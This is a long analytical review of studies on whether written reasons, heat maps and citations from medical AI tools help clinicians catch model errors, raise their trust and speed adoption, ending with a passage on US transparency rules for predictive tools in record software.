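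Reliability figures have the same weakness as subgroup testing, because someone has to choose the groups. Figures broken down by sex would not have revealed a model that was biased by age. Narrow groups also contain few patients. If the model was right for 14 of the last 20 similar patients, its true accuracy in that group could easily be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, which is too wide for the clinician to judge whether to follow it.

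Where the numbers are large enough to be clear, the hospital may not need to show them to anyone. If it knows that the model is right for fewer than half of patients over 80, it can hide the rating for those patients or stop using the model until the supplier repairs it. Either step would protect patients without relying on a busy clinician to notice the error.

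## Whether written reasons and citations help clinicians catch errors

Unlike a heat map, a written reason contains a medical claim that a clinician can check, even if the text does not reflect how the model reached its output. For example, if the reason given is that a mole has an irregular border, the clinician can look at the border.

Three studies published in 2026 tested written reasons or citations on doctors, with results that seem to conflict. Primary care physicians gained less from a model when it gave written reasons, though the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists gained most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. Physicians in dermatology became more accurate with a tool that cited sources, but they often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

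### Lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays in an experiment. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI. The simplest display gave only the model's diagnosis and confidence. The others added a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons.

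A classifier made each diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, to explain it. GPT-4V had no access to how the classifier had reached the diagnosis, so its written reasons were only a case for that diagnosis. The prompt also asked for a short list of criteria that GPT-4V was certain of, so readers saw evidence for the diagnosis and none against it.

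In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, of which the classifier labelled 10 correctly. People's accuracy rose from 69.7% without the classifier to 75.8% with it. Almost all of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and people became no better at recognising melanomas. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

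| Display | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons helped lay people most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The gap between the two effects was 34.5 points with written reasons and 23.2 with the diagnosis alone, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.032). The extra benefit and the extra harm could each be due to chance, so the evidence that written reasons made people more deferential is stronger than the evidence that they increased either the benefit or the harm.

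A developer who looked only at average accuracy would probably choose the written reasons. On these figures, they lead to higher average accuracy than the diagnosis alone as long as the model is wrong less than about 42% of the time, and almost any model worth using is.

Lay people also seemed to pay little attention to how good the reasons were. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the model was right, written reasons they rated poorly still raised accuracy more than poorly rated heat maps or sets of similar images did. GPT-4V rarely invented a sign of disease, but it often relied on ambiguous ones. For one harmless but unusual mole that the classifier had called a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that written reasons also made people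 more confident in their wrong answers.

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of 34 skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without the model, they put the right diagnosis first for only 11.5% of the images, while the model was right on roughly 79%. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw the model's diagnosis alone, 21.6 when it came with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written reasons.

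Physicians did 8.1 points worse with written reasons than with the bare diagnosis, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). Zewe's statement that clinicians did best with the prediction alone is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. When the researchers counted an answer as right if any of the three diagnoses was correct, physicians gained more with heat maps (48.8 points) than with the bare diagnosis (45.0). Written reasons came last on both measures.

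Physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written reasons (0.494) than when they worked without the model (0.084). This could be a benefit, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist. However, the reported *p*-value implies that the 0.494 correlation comes from only about 26 physicians. It probably means that more confident physicians were more accurate, not that each physician knew which of her own answers were wrong.

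### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. They think lay people use an explanation to form a belief, while physicians use it to check a diagnosis they already have in mind.

But the physicians would have given few right answers even without advice, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Lay people who saw written reasons for wrong advice lost 21.1 points from a starting accuracy of about 70%, or roughly 30% of their right answers. The same proportional loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by only about 3.5 points. Each physician saw two or three images with wrong advice, fewer than 400 in total. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have answered about 45 of these correctly without advice, or 11 for each display. A 30% loss would be about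 three right answers per display, which the experiment could not reliably distinguish from no loss.

Accuracy also misses most of the ways a physician can follow wrong advice. If a physician mistakes lymphoma of the skin for eczema, then switches to the model's diagnosis of psoriasis, she has followed wrong advice, but her score is still zero. Without the model, the physicians would have been wrong about nearly nine in ten images, so most of their opportunities to follow wrong advice were of this kind.

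Jabbour's biased model did mislead hospital clinicians, who were right 73% of the time on their own and so had more correct answers that wrong advice could change. Their task was different, but the result is a reason to doubt that physicians in general resist wrong advice as well as Xu's physicians appeared to.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task by giving the physicians' images to 320 medical students. The students were more deferential than the physicians, by 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This comparison is fairer than the one with lay people, but it counted people as deferential if they gave no right answers on the images where the model was wrong. That measure would wrongly include someone who ignored the model but couldn't diagnose those images.

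The flaw is easiest to see in the melanoma task, where the model was wrong about two images per person. Someone who ignores the model and is right half the time will miss both images 25% of the time, while someone who is right 80% of the time will miss both 4% of the time. The less accurate person is about six times as likely to count as deferential, although neither followed the model. This also weakens the finding that the most deferential people were the least accurate when working alone (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people), because the measure would produce some difference of this kind even if nobody followed the model.

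### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) obtained a seemingly opposite result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a New England Journal of Medicine quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis without seeing the quiz's multiple-choice options. One group of 24 worked without a model. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning ending in a diagnosis.

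| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| Model right | 75% | 65% (first entry) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no model | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 25.0% to 30.6% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 30.4% |

Where the last row gives two figures, the lower one is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the higher one is for wrong diagnoses with an incorrect explanation.

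Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the only group that clearly did better than those without a model. They also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a single diagnosis, though the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of these researchers work, told the public that such explanations help doctors evaluate recommendations critically.

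The figures on wrong advice do not support that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (28 of 92 decisions, or 30%) as with the single diagnosis (34 of 120, or 28%). These numbers are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

The same method suggests that the reasoning's whole 7.2-point advantage probably came from cases where the model was right. In those cases, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis in 340 of 368 decisions with the reasoning (92%) and in 320 of 360 with the single diagnosis (89%). These correct answers made up 73.9% and 66.7% of all decisions, including those where the model was wrong. About 4.4 of the 7.2 points arose because the model was right about one more case out of 20 with the reasoning, and the other 2.8 because radiologists accepted its right answers more often.

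Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis, enough to raise accuracy from 89% to 93%. This is good evidence that the model's extra right answer does not account for the whole benefit. But the analysis combines right and wrong outputs in one figure, which would be higher with the reasoning even if radiologists had only become more willing to accept right advice. To test the claim about correcting errors, the researchers would have to estimate the effect separately for wrong outputs.

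Another check included only the cases in which all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no statistically significant effect. Such high accuracy suggests the model was right in nearly all of these cases, so the check provides little evidence about errors.

The advantage over the single diagnosis also shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5 when the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts. That adjustment may go too far, since reasoning has to be longer than a bare answer. Each group had only 23 or 24 radiologists, so one group may have been more skilled by chance, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge.

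A hospital could still reasonably ask a model for step-by-step reasoning, because patients benefit when reading it leads a radiologist to accept a correct diagnosis she would otherwise have dismissed. But the hospital shouldn't count on the reasoning to protect patients when the model is wrong.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

In Spitzer's experiment, a list of possible diagnoses seems to have led radiologists to settle on one too early, although doctors are taught to make such lists to avoid this. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time if it wasn't.

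Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the second was right, and a radiologist could have found it without looking beyond the list. Radiologists may have treated the order as a measure of probability, although GPT-4 didn't calculate any probabilities to rank the diagnoses.

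The comparison with the other displays is also uneven, because the model was wrong about seven cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning. The additional errors may have been unusually convincing and would have misled radiologists in any format. Even so, the difference between the displays is large enough that a hospital should test a list before assuming that it encourages independent thought.

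### Citations that seem to support an answer

Physicians who used CORA, the dermatology assistant that cites sources, adopted its right advice 64.3% of the time and resisted its wrong advice 64.6% of the time. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to rate whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they agreed with it. Both rates differed greatly between answers that seemed to have support and answers that didn't.

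| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | adopted 93 of 121 (76.9%) | adopted 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | resisted 8 of 23 (34.8%) | resisted 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In the cases in the table, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer and 67% of the time when none did. Physicians therefore had good reason to favor answers with apparent support, and doing so helped them correct many of their own mistakes. But it also led them to abandon a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

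Chanda and colleagues think the main problem is that a source can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. For example, a guideline that recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for rosacea doesn't settle whether to prescribe it to a pregnant patient with rosacea, because doctors usually avoid the drug in pregnancy. A physician who checks the citation will find that it is genuine and relevant, and may not check whether the recommendation applies to her.

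The physicians probably read the sources more carefully than they would in a clinic, because they had to rate every one before giving a final answer and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that reputation wouldn't influence the ratings. A commercial product would normally show those names, which could make a misleading citation more persuasive.

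The study doesn't establish that citations caused physicians to defer to CORA's answer. Physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. All of them saw citations, so the study can't show whether they would have resisted more or less without any. The figures on resistance also come from only 48 decisions.

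Experiments outside medicine make a causal effect more plausible. Chanda and colleagues refer to one in which citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people estimated used-car prices with advice based on photographs and specifications. They were more likely to follow the advice when shown that the two sources agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether the sources agreed or not.

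Chanda and colleagues propose a test of whether citations help doctors catch errors. Right and wrong answers would each appear with citations that support the answer, citations that only match its topic, citations that contradict it, or no citations.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies concerns how readily doctors accepted correct advice. None of the three showed that written reasons or citations made doctors better at rejecting wrong advice. Radiologists rejected wrong advice about equally often with and without the reasoning. Xu's experiment found no clear difference between displays, but it had little chance of detecting one. The CORA study did not test a version without citations.

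The texts also differed. GPT-4 wrote its step-by-step reasoning before its diagnosis, so the reasoning could have improved the diagnosis. GPT-4V was given a diagnosis to justify, so its text could only change how convincing that diagnosis was. A hospital that adds written reasons to an existing image classifier would be doing what Xu and colleagues tested, so it shouldn't expect the improvement that Spitzer and colleagues reported.

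Expertise may account for some of the difference, because checking a medical claim takes medical knowledge. Spitzer's radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and were judging images in their own field. Xu's physicians had an average of six years in practice and could rarely name the disease unaided, so many of them probably had no firm diagnosis to check the text against. But expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with explanations than without, although the average rose.

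### Seeing the model's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the model's answer. In half of the conditions, people made a diagnosis, then saw the model's answer and decided again. In the other half, they saw the model's answer from the start, then reconsidered the image after the answer had disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, both for lay people and for physicians.

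More people were deferential by the researchers' measure when the model's answer came first. The share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which could be due to chance, and by 19.0 points among physicians who saw written reasons. The researchers assigned the order at random, so differences in skill are less of a problem here than in the comparison with students. But so few physicians saw written reasons in each order that 19 points is only about four or five people.

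The researchers advise asking clinicians for a diagnosis before showing them the model's. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary evidence from experiments with simulated patients, in which suggestions improved family doctors' accuracy when the doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

Both findings could be correct. A doctor who has no diagnosis in mind will probably accept a suggestion more readily, whether it is right or wrong. Whether that helps on balance depends on how often the model is right when it and the doctor disagree. An early suggestion may therefore suit a family doctor using a strong model for an unfamiliar disease, while a specialist whose judgment is as good as the model's has more reason to make a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion.

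Committing to an answer before seeing the tool's also offers limited protection against its errors. All of CORA's users did this, and they still abandoned most of their right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

### What stronger models change

Xu et al. and Spitzer et al. used models from the GPT-4 generation, which newer ones have far surpassed. The CORA study used Llama 4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers, rather than the strongest model available. CORA answered about 87% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly with Llama 4 and 93% with GPT-5, which stronger models have since replaced. On recent case reports that the models could not have seen in training, its accuracy was 62% with Llama 4 and 81% with GPT-5.

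When a model makes fewer errors, persuasive explanations have fewer chances to do harm. In Xu's experiment with lay people, the model was wrong about one image in six, and written reasons for those wrong answers led people to give about 35 fewer right answers per 1,000 images. If the model had been wrong about one image in 20 and each error had been equally persuasive, the loss would have been about 11. The loss would have stayed at 35 only if nearly everyone who would have been right on their own had followed the wrong advice.

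But a stronger model's errors may be harder to spot. Xu and colleagues noticed that people did better than their classifier on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features. Better models may stop making those mistakes, so the remaining errors would be ones that doctors also make. The written reasons from better models may also contain fewer false claims for a doctor to notice. None of the three studies compared how well doctors catch errors from weaker and stronger models.

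Overriding the model also becomes riskier as it makes fewer errors, because a larger share of objections will be mistaken unless doctors get better at choosing when to object. In the CORA study, physicians rejected right advice in 61 cases and wrong advice in 31. The study's counts imply that they would have answered about 87.5% of the questions correctly if they had always followed the tool, compared with the 82.6% they achieved using their own judgment.

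Rare errors are also harder to study. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study tested whether a physician would keep a right answer when the tool gave a wrong one. If the tool had made half as many errors, only about 24 would have. Researchers who test the newest models will need to recruit many more physicians or add wrong answers deliberately, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

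## Whether explanations win trust and get tools used

Explanations could help patients even if they rarely help clinicians catch errors. A clinician who distrusts an accurate model may ignore it, and an explanation might persuade her to use it. In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) attributes hospitals' slow adoption of AI partly to clinicians' low trust in it and partly to a conflict with evidence-based medicine, in which physicians reach decisions through critical discussion. Explanations would increase use in this way only if they increase trust and trust leads to use. Researchers have studied the first link far more than the second.

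### What the reviews found

In medical imaging, most studies that measured trust found that explanations raised it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies. Thirty-three measured trust or confidence directly, and 24 of those reported an increase. Of the 34 that measured diagnostic performance, 23 reported an improvement. Jackson and colleagues, who reviewed AI-assisted decisions across medicine, found a much more even split on trust, although they wrote in their abstract, without qualification, that explanations increased it.

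| | Studies | Increase | Decrease | Mixed or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, medical imaging | 33 | 24 | 1 | 8 |
| Trust, medicine in general | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Performance, medical imaging | 34 | 23 | 1 | 10 |
| Performance, medicine in general | 13 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Study size may explain some of the difference. Jackson and colleagues accepted only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, while about two-thirds of the imaging studies had 10 clinicians or fewer. The imaging reviewers rated 31 of their studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as low, partly because they rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians high-risk.

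The imaging review's count for performance also mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of the model's answers. It includes studies that compared clinicians using an explained model with clinicians using no model, so some of the 23 improvements may come from the answers. One of its positive examples is the experiment with neurosurgeons, in which nearly all of the improvement came from the model's prediction and very little from the heat map.

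Other healthcare reviews also report mixed results. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones can leave it unchanged or reduce it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported benefits, 22 reported that some formats added mental effort or led people to rely too much on the model, and at least seven reported both.

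*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from many fields, including medicine, and measured people's accuracy rather than their trust. Among 7,706 participants who received a model's advice either with or without an explanation, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Participants given advice with explanations outperformed those given no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit probably came from the advice.

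Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns about bias, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which could easily be due to chance. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Nobody has shown the same pattern for trust among clinicians, but so many of the imaging studies have a high risk of bias that their 24 positive results on trust deserve some suspicion.

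The two reviews disagree about whether the kind of explanation matters. The imaging reviewers favour explanations based on examples, such as similar cases or altered images. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 participants, who were not medical experts, preferred altered images to heat maps. Example-based or contrasting explanations helped clinicians in two studies, but these had only 10 and 16 participants. Haag found no significant difference between three kinds of explanation: lists or maps of influential features, examples, and descriptions of what would change the model's answer. Average results therefore give a hospital little reason to pay more for one format, though a format could still suit a particular task.

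### When more trust is a bad result

More trust is useful only if the clinician trusted the model too little. Suppose she believes that a model is right for 60% of patients. An explanation that raises her trust corrects a mistake if the model is right for 85%, but makes her mistake worse if it is right for 45%. A questionnaire would record the same increase in both cases, because it measures how she feels about the model and not how often the model is right.

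A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which explanations made clinicians more doubtful of incorrect advice. Both would count as failures in a simple tally of whether explanations raised trust. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers stop aiming for more trust and instead ask whether clinicians accept advice only when they should.

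Few researchers have taken this approach. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 relied on self-reports. In the imaging review, only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer users of a model, for instance by including cases the model had got wrong. Two of the six found explanations helped, two found they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, 10 clinicians followed the model's predictions 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it had misclassified.

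Clinicians are also poor judges of how well they understand an explanation. The imaging review describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding of six kinds of model output. If the same is true elsewhere, doctors who call an explanation clear in a survey may have found it easy to read but still misunderstood it.

More explanation can also make a model look worse than it is. In the breast ultrasound experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, clinicians rated the same model as less understandable and less accurate when they saw the most detailed display instead of the diagnosis alone. The average rating for understandability fell from 3.18 to 2.72, and the rating for accuracy fell from 3.04 to 2.79. Their trust also fell slightly, but that could have been due to chance.

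### What clinicians ask for

Interviews show in more detail what would persuade clinicians to use a model. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV clinicians in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts whether treatment will stop controlling the virus. The group included physicians, pharmacists, nurses and social workers. For each of three invented patients, the screen showed a risk level and the features that influenced it.

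One clinician said they would open the explanation only if the model's rating differed from their own impression of the patient. Wu and colleagues treat this as how clinicians generally use explanations, which is plausible but rests on a single quoted interview. Other clinicians wanted to see the model's reasons routinely, and one said clearer information about how the tool calculated risk would increase her trust.

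If clinicians do behave this way, explanations would take up less time than designers might fear. When a clinician and a model agree, the model's answer doesn't change the decision, so skipping the explanation does little harm unless both are wrong. In that case, the clinician would miss evidence that might have made her reconsider. They are most likely to share an error when the model has learned from doctors' mistaken diagnoses.

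The HIV clinicians also wanted help deciding what to do. One said that the amount of virus in a patient's blood was already enough to judge the risk, and that "a risk needs an intervention". Another wanted to know how much of a patient's risk came from lack of transport, so that the clinic could deal with that first.

Clinicians cannot safely answer that question from a feature list, because a feature that raises the score may not be what puts the patient at risk. Homelessness, for example, could raise the score partly because homeless patients in the records had other problems that housing would not solve. The clinicians were asking for evidence about treatments and services, which has to come from studies of them.

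Some of their other requests would be much easier to meet. The mock-up numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, so clinicians couldn't tell when a test had taken place. One clinician wanted to know how old a record of drug use was. A date beside each entry would let clinicians notice when the model was using outdated information, even if they didn't understand how it combined the entries.

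Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared more about what to do with an output than about technical transparency, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions. But they said they had little legal or organisational support when a model was uncertain or wrong, and an on-screen explanation would not provide that support.

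Psychologists at a Danish online clinic were more interested in how the model worked. Kelly and colleagues asked them to try a model that uses patients' questionnaires to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists liked seeing how uncertain each prediction was. They also liked seeing evidence for and against it, which resembled their own reasoning. They were willing to rely on the model for low-risk work such as preparing for an interview, if the clinic had a separate way to flag suicide risk. To keep trusting it, they wanted continuing data on how well it performed.

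These are small groups, and people who try a mock-up with invented patients don't have to live with the consequences or fit the tool into a busy day. Their requests are still useful because they distinguish several things that "trust" can mean. A clinician may think a model's reasons make sense but still refuse to use it because nobody has tested it on patients like hers.

Surveys could show how much explanations matter compared with other obstacles, but only if respondents have to choose between them. *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology* reports 65 responses from a trial of cancer models on a European testing platform. Only 23% agreed that they did not miss additional explanations, 41% that they could clearly explain the findings to patients, and 49% that they could imagine the model fitting into their existing work. The project's researchers conclude that they should add features such as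 heat maps.

The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. The other 77% include people who were neutral, and the double negative in the question may have confused some. Respondents also didn't have to choose between better explanations and other benefits. A doctor who would like a heat map might prefer a trial at her own hospital, protection from liability or fewer clicks. Jackson and colleagues mention a study in which sharing a model's performance figures increased clinicians' trust, so explanations are not the only way to raise it.

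### What earned acceptance in hospitals

Very few studies have tested explanations while clinicians treated real patients. The imaging review found four conducted in real or nearly real conditions. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19, along with heat maps, but did not change their diagnoses. They may have had better evidence from other tests, so they were not necessarily wrong to ignore the model. Another study found a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres.

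Duke University Hospital began using a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018, without explanations for individual scores. Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2020), some of whom built the tool, describe the project in *The Human Body Is a Black Box*. A neural network estimated each patient's risk. Rapid response nurses watched the results and phoned the emergency physician about patients who seemed in danger, and the physician decided what to do.

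Sendak and colleagues attribute the tool's acceptance to how the team worked with the staff who would use it. The team defined the problem with them, built relationships with them, left decisions to their professional judgment and kept asking for feedback. The telephone call probably mattered as well, because the physician could discuss the patient with a nurse instead of receiving only a score. The Duke team also produced a one-page label that described the model's purpose, performance and limits, but Sepsis Watch provided no explanations for individual cases.

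TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, was widely used at five hospitals. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) report in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* that physicians or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts over two years and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to the next one.

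In interviews for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians said they had come to trust TREWS through experience using it, expert endorsement and evidence that it worked. They also valued being able to disagree with it. Most did not understand machine learning deeply. But TREWS did show some of the patient information behind an alert, so its success doesn't prove that clinicians would have accepted a score alone.

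The developers of both systems took part in these studies, and neither hospital group compared the same tool with and without explanations. Sepsis Watch is good evidence that a hospital can introduce an opaque model without explaining each case. It does not show whether explanations would have sped up acceptance, or whether an opaque model would succeed at a hospital that put less effort into its staff.

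A clinic in Beijing is a clearer example of doctors using a model more for reasons other than explanations. Glavcom's *ШІ може точно діагностувати хвороби очей*, a Ukrainian news report on a study in *Nature Medicine*, describes an eye clinic designed around AI. Five months after it opened, staff used the AI workflow in only 41 of 1,113 examinations in a month, or about 4%. The researchers then made the system faster and cut the steps and typing it required. The next month, staff used it in 259 of 1,126 examinations, or 23%.

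Use could have risen for other reasons, since the comparison covered only two months and had no control group. The researchers had also improved the model by retraining it on 1,426 carefully labelled images. Still, the change was large and quick, and the report does not mention explanations as part of it. Even after the redesign, staff used the AI in fewer than a quarter of examinations.

### How much time an explanation takes

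Explanations give clinicians more to read, which could reduce use if they avoid slow tools. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports an experiment in which 87 optometrists decided which patients to refer for possible glaucoma. Those who saw only the model's recommendation were significantly faster than those who worked alone. Those who also saw an explanation, either a list of influential features or a set of scores, took about as long as those who worked alone.

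*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that optometrists were right in 51% of cases alone and 60% with the model, and that explanations did not improve on this. The model alone was right in 80% of cases. Explanations made some optometrists unsure when to trust the model, and post hoc explanations led them to follow more of its wrong recommendations.

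In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They decided more quickly when they saw the model's answer and its explanation than when they saw the answer alone or worked unaided. Adding the explanation to the answer had little further effect on their overall accuracy.

*The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* reports that inexperienced ophthalmologists took longer over images of the cornea when they had a model's answer than when they worked alone. Adding a map of the important areas partly reduced the delay. They still seemed a little slower than without the model, though the difference could have been due to chance.

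The form of the explanation may account for these results. A mark on an image can shorten a doctor's search, while a list of features adds to her reading. But marks can also save time dangerously, if the doctor stops looking elsewhere. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. One participant came to trust the model enough to check only the events it had flagged, which saved time but left no way to find awakenings the model had missed.

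The same study suggests that some of the delay is temporary. Participants were slower with explanations at first, partly because the study required them to engage with each one, but they sped up as the explanations became familiar. Some eventually took about as long with explanations as without. Experiments that give clinicians a new display for a single session may therefore overestimate how much it would slow them in the long term.

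*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports how long two clinicians spent reading explanations of predictions about whether patients needed to go into hospital. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP list and more than 30 on each decision tree. They were describing their thoughts aloud, which slows reading, so clinicians at work would probably need less time.

For a sepsis warning, false alarms would multiply the time spent reading explanations. At the threshold Wong, Currey and colleagues examined in the Epic model, clinicians would see roughly four to eight flagged patients for every one with sepsis. At 17 seconds per explanation, they would read for about one to two minutes per real case. That is short compared with the time it takes to assess and treat the patient, but longer than many clinicians will accept for an alert that is usually wrong. Strong and colleagues report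 that frequent false alarms already add to the work of reviewing a model's output.

### Whether opacity has slowed adoption

Hospitals use many models that doctors can't understand. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,000 entries by the end of 2024, many of them neural networks that analyse images. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's second sepsis model, although it is harder to interpret than the first. In many such cases, managers choose the software, and it appears on clinicians' screens whether or not they trust it. Clinicians' trust then has more effect on whether they act on the output than on whether the hospital installs the tool.

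Physicians have also adopted AI quickly. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% said they used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Much of this use was for documentation and similar tasks, where physicians can read the result and correct it. The figure is therefore weak evidence about diagnosis, where they often cannot tell from the output alone whether it is right.

Language models are as opaque as any models in medicine, but doctors may like them partly because they answer in sentences, give reasons and often cite sources. Their popularity therefore does not show that doctors are indifferent to explanations. The reasons a model gives may not describe how it reached its answer, so a tool can satisfy a doctor's wish for an explanation while remaining just as opaque.

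The number of devices on the market is also an incomplete measure of adoption. A company can get clearance for a device that hardly anyone uses, and nobody keeps a list of the tools that hospitals rejected because they were opaque. Opacity has not prevented adoption, but it could have slowed it. The demand for explanations could have slowed it too, by making developers build and test features that did little to help clinicians.

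No study appears to have measured either delay. The experiments on reading time measure seconds per patient, and the interviews record what clinicians think would persuade them. Measuring the effect on adoption would require a group of hospitals to introduce the same model with explanations at some randomly chosen sites and without them at others. Researchers would record how long each site took to start using the model routinely, and how often clinicians followed it when it was right and when it was wrong.

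## What transparency rules require and what they cost

Changes in the law could provide a rough version of that experiment. American developers of hospital record software have had to document their predictive tools since the start of 2025, a duty that ends on December 28, 2026. American device law lets some software reach the market faster if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. The European Union has passed a law that requires documentation and some explanation, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

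### Model cards in American record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but healthcare providers need certified software to take part in a programme that affects their Medicare payments, as the National Law Review explains. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

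ONC's HTI-1 rule, completed in December 2023, revised the requirements for software that supports clinical decisions (ONC, 2024). The new duties applied to predictive tools that developers supplied as part of their certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). For each tool, the developer had to provide what ONC calls source attributes, in effect a model card. The rule required 31 of them, up from 14 in the original proposal (Mondaq, *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*). They included the tool's purpose, intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and whether anyone had validated it externally. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their tools.

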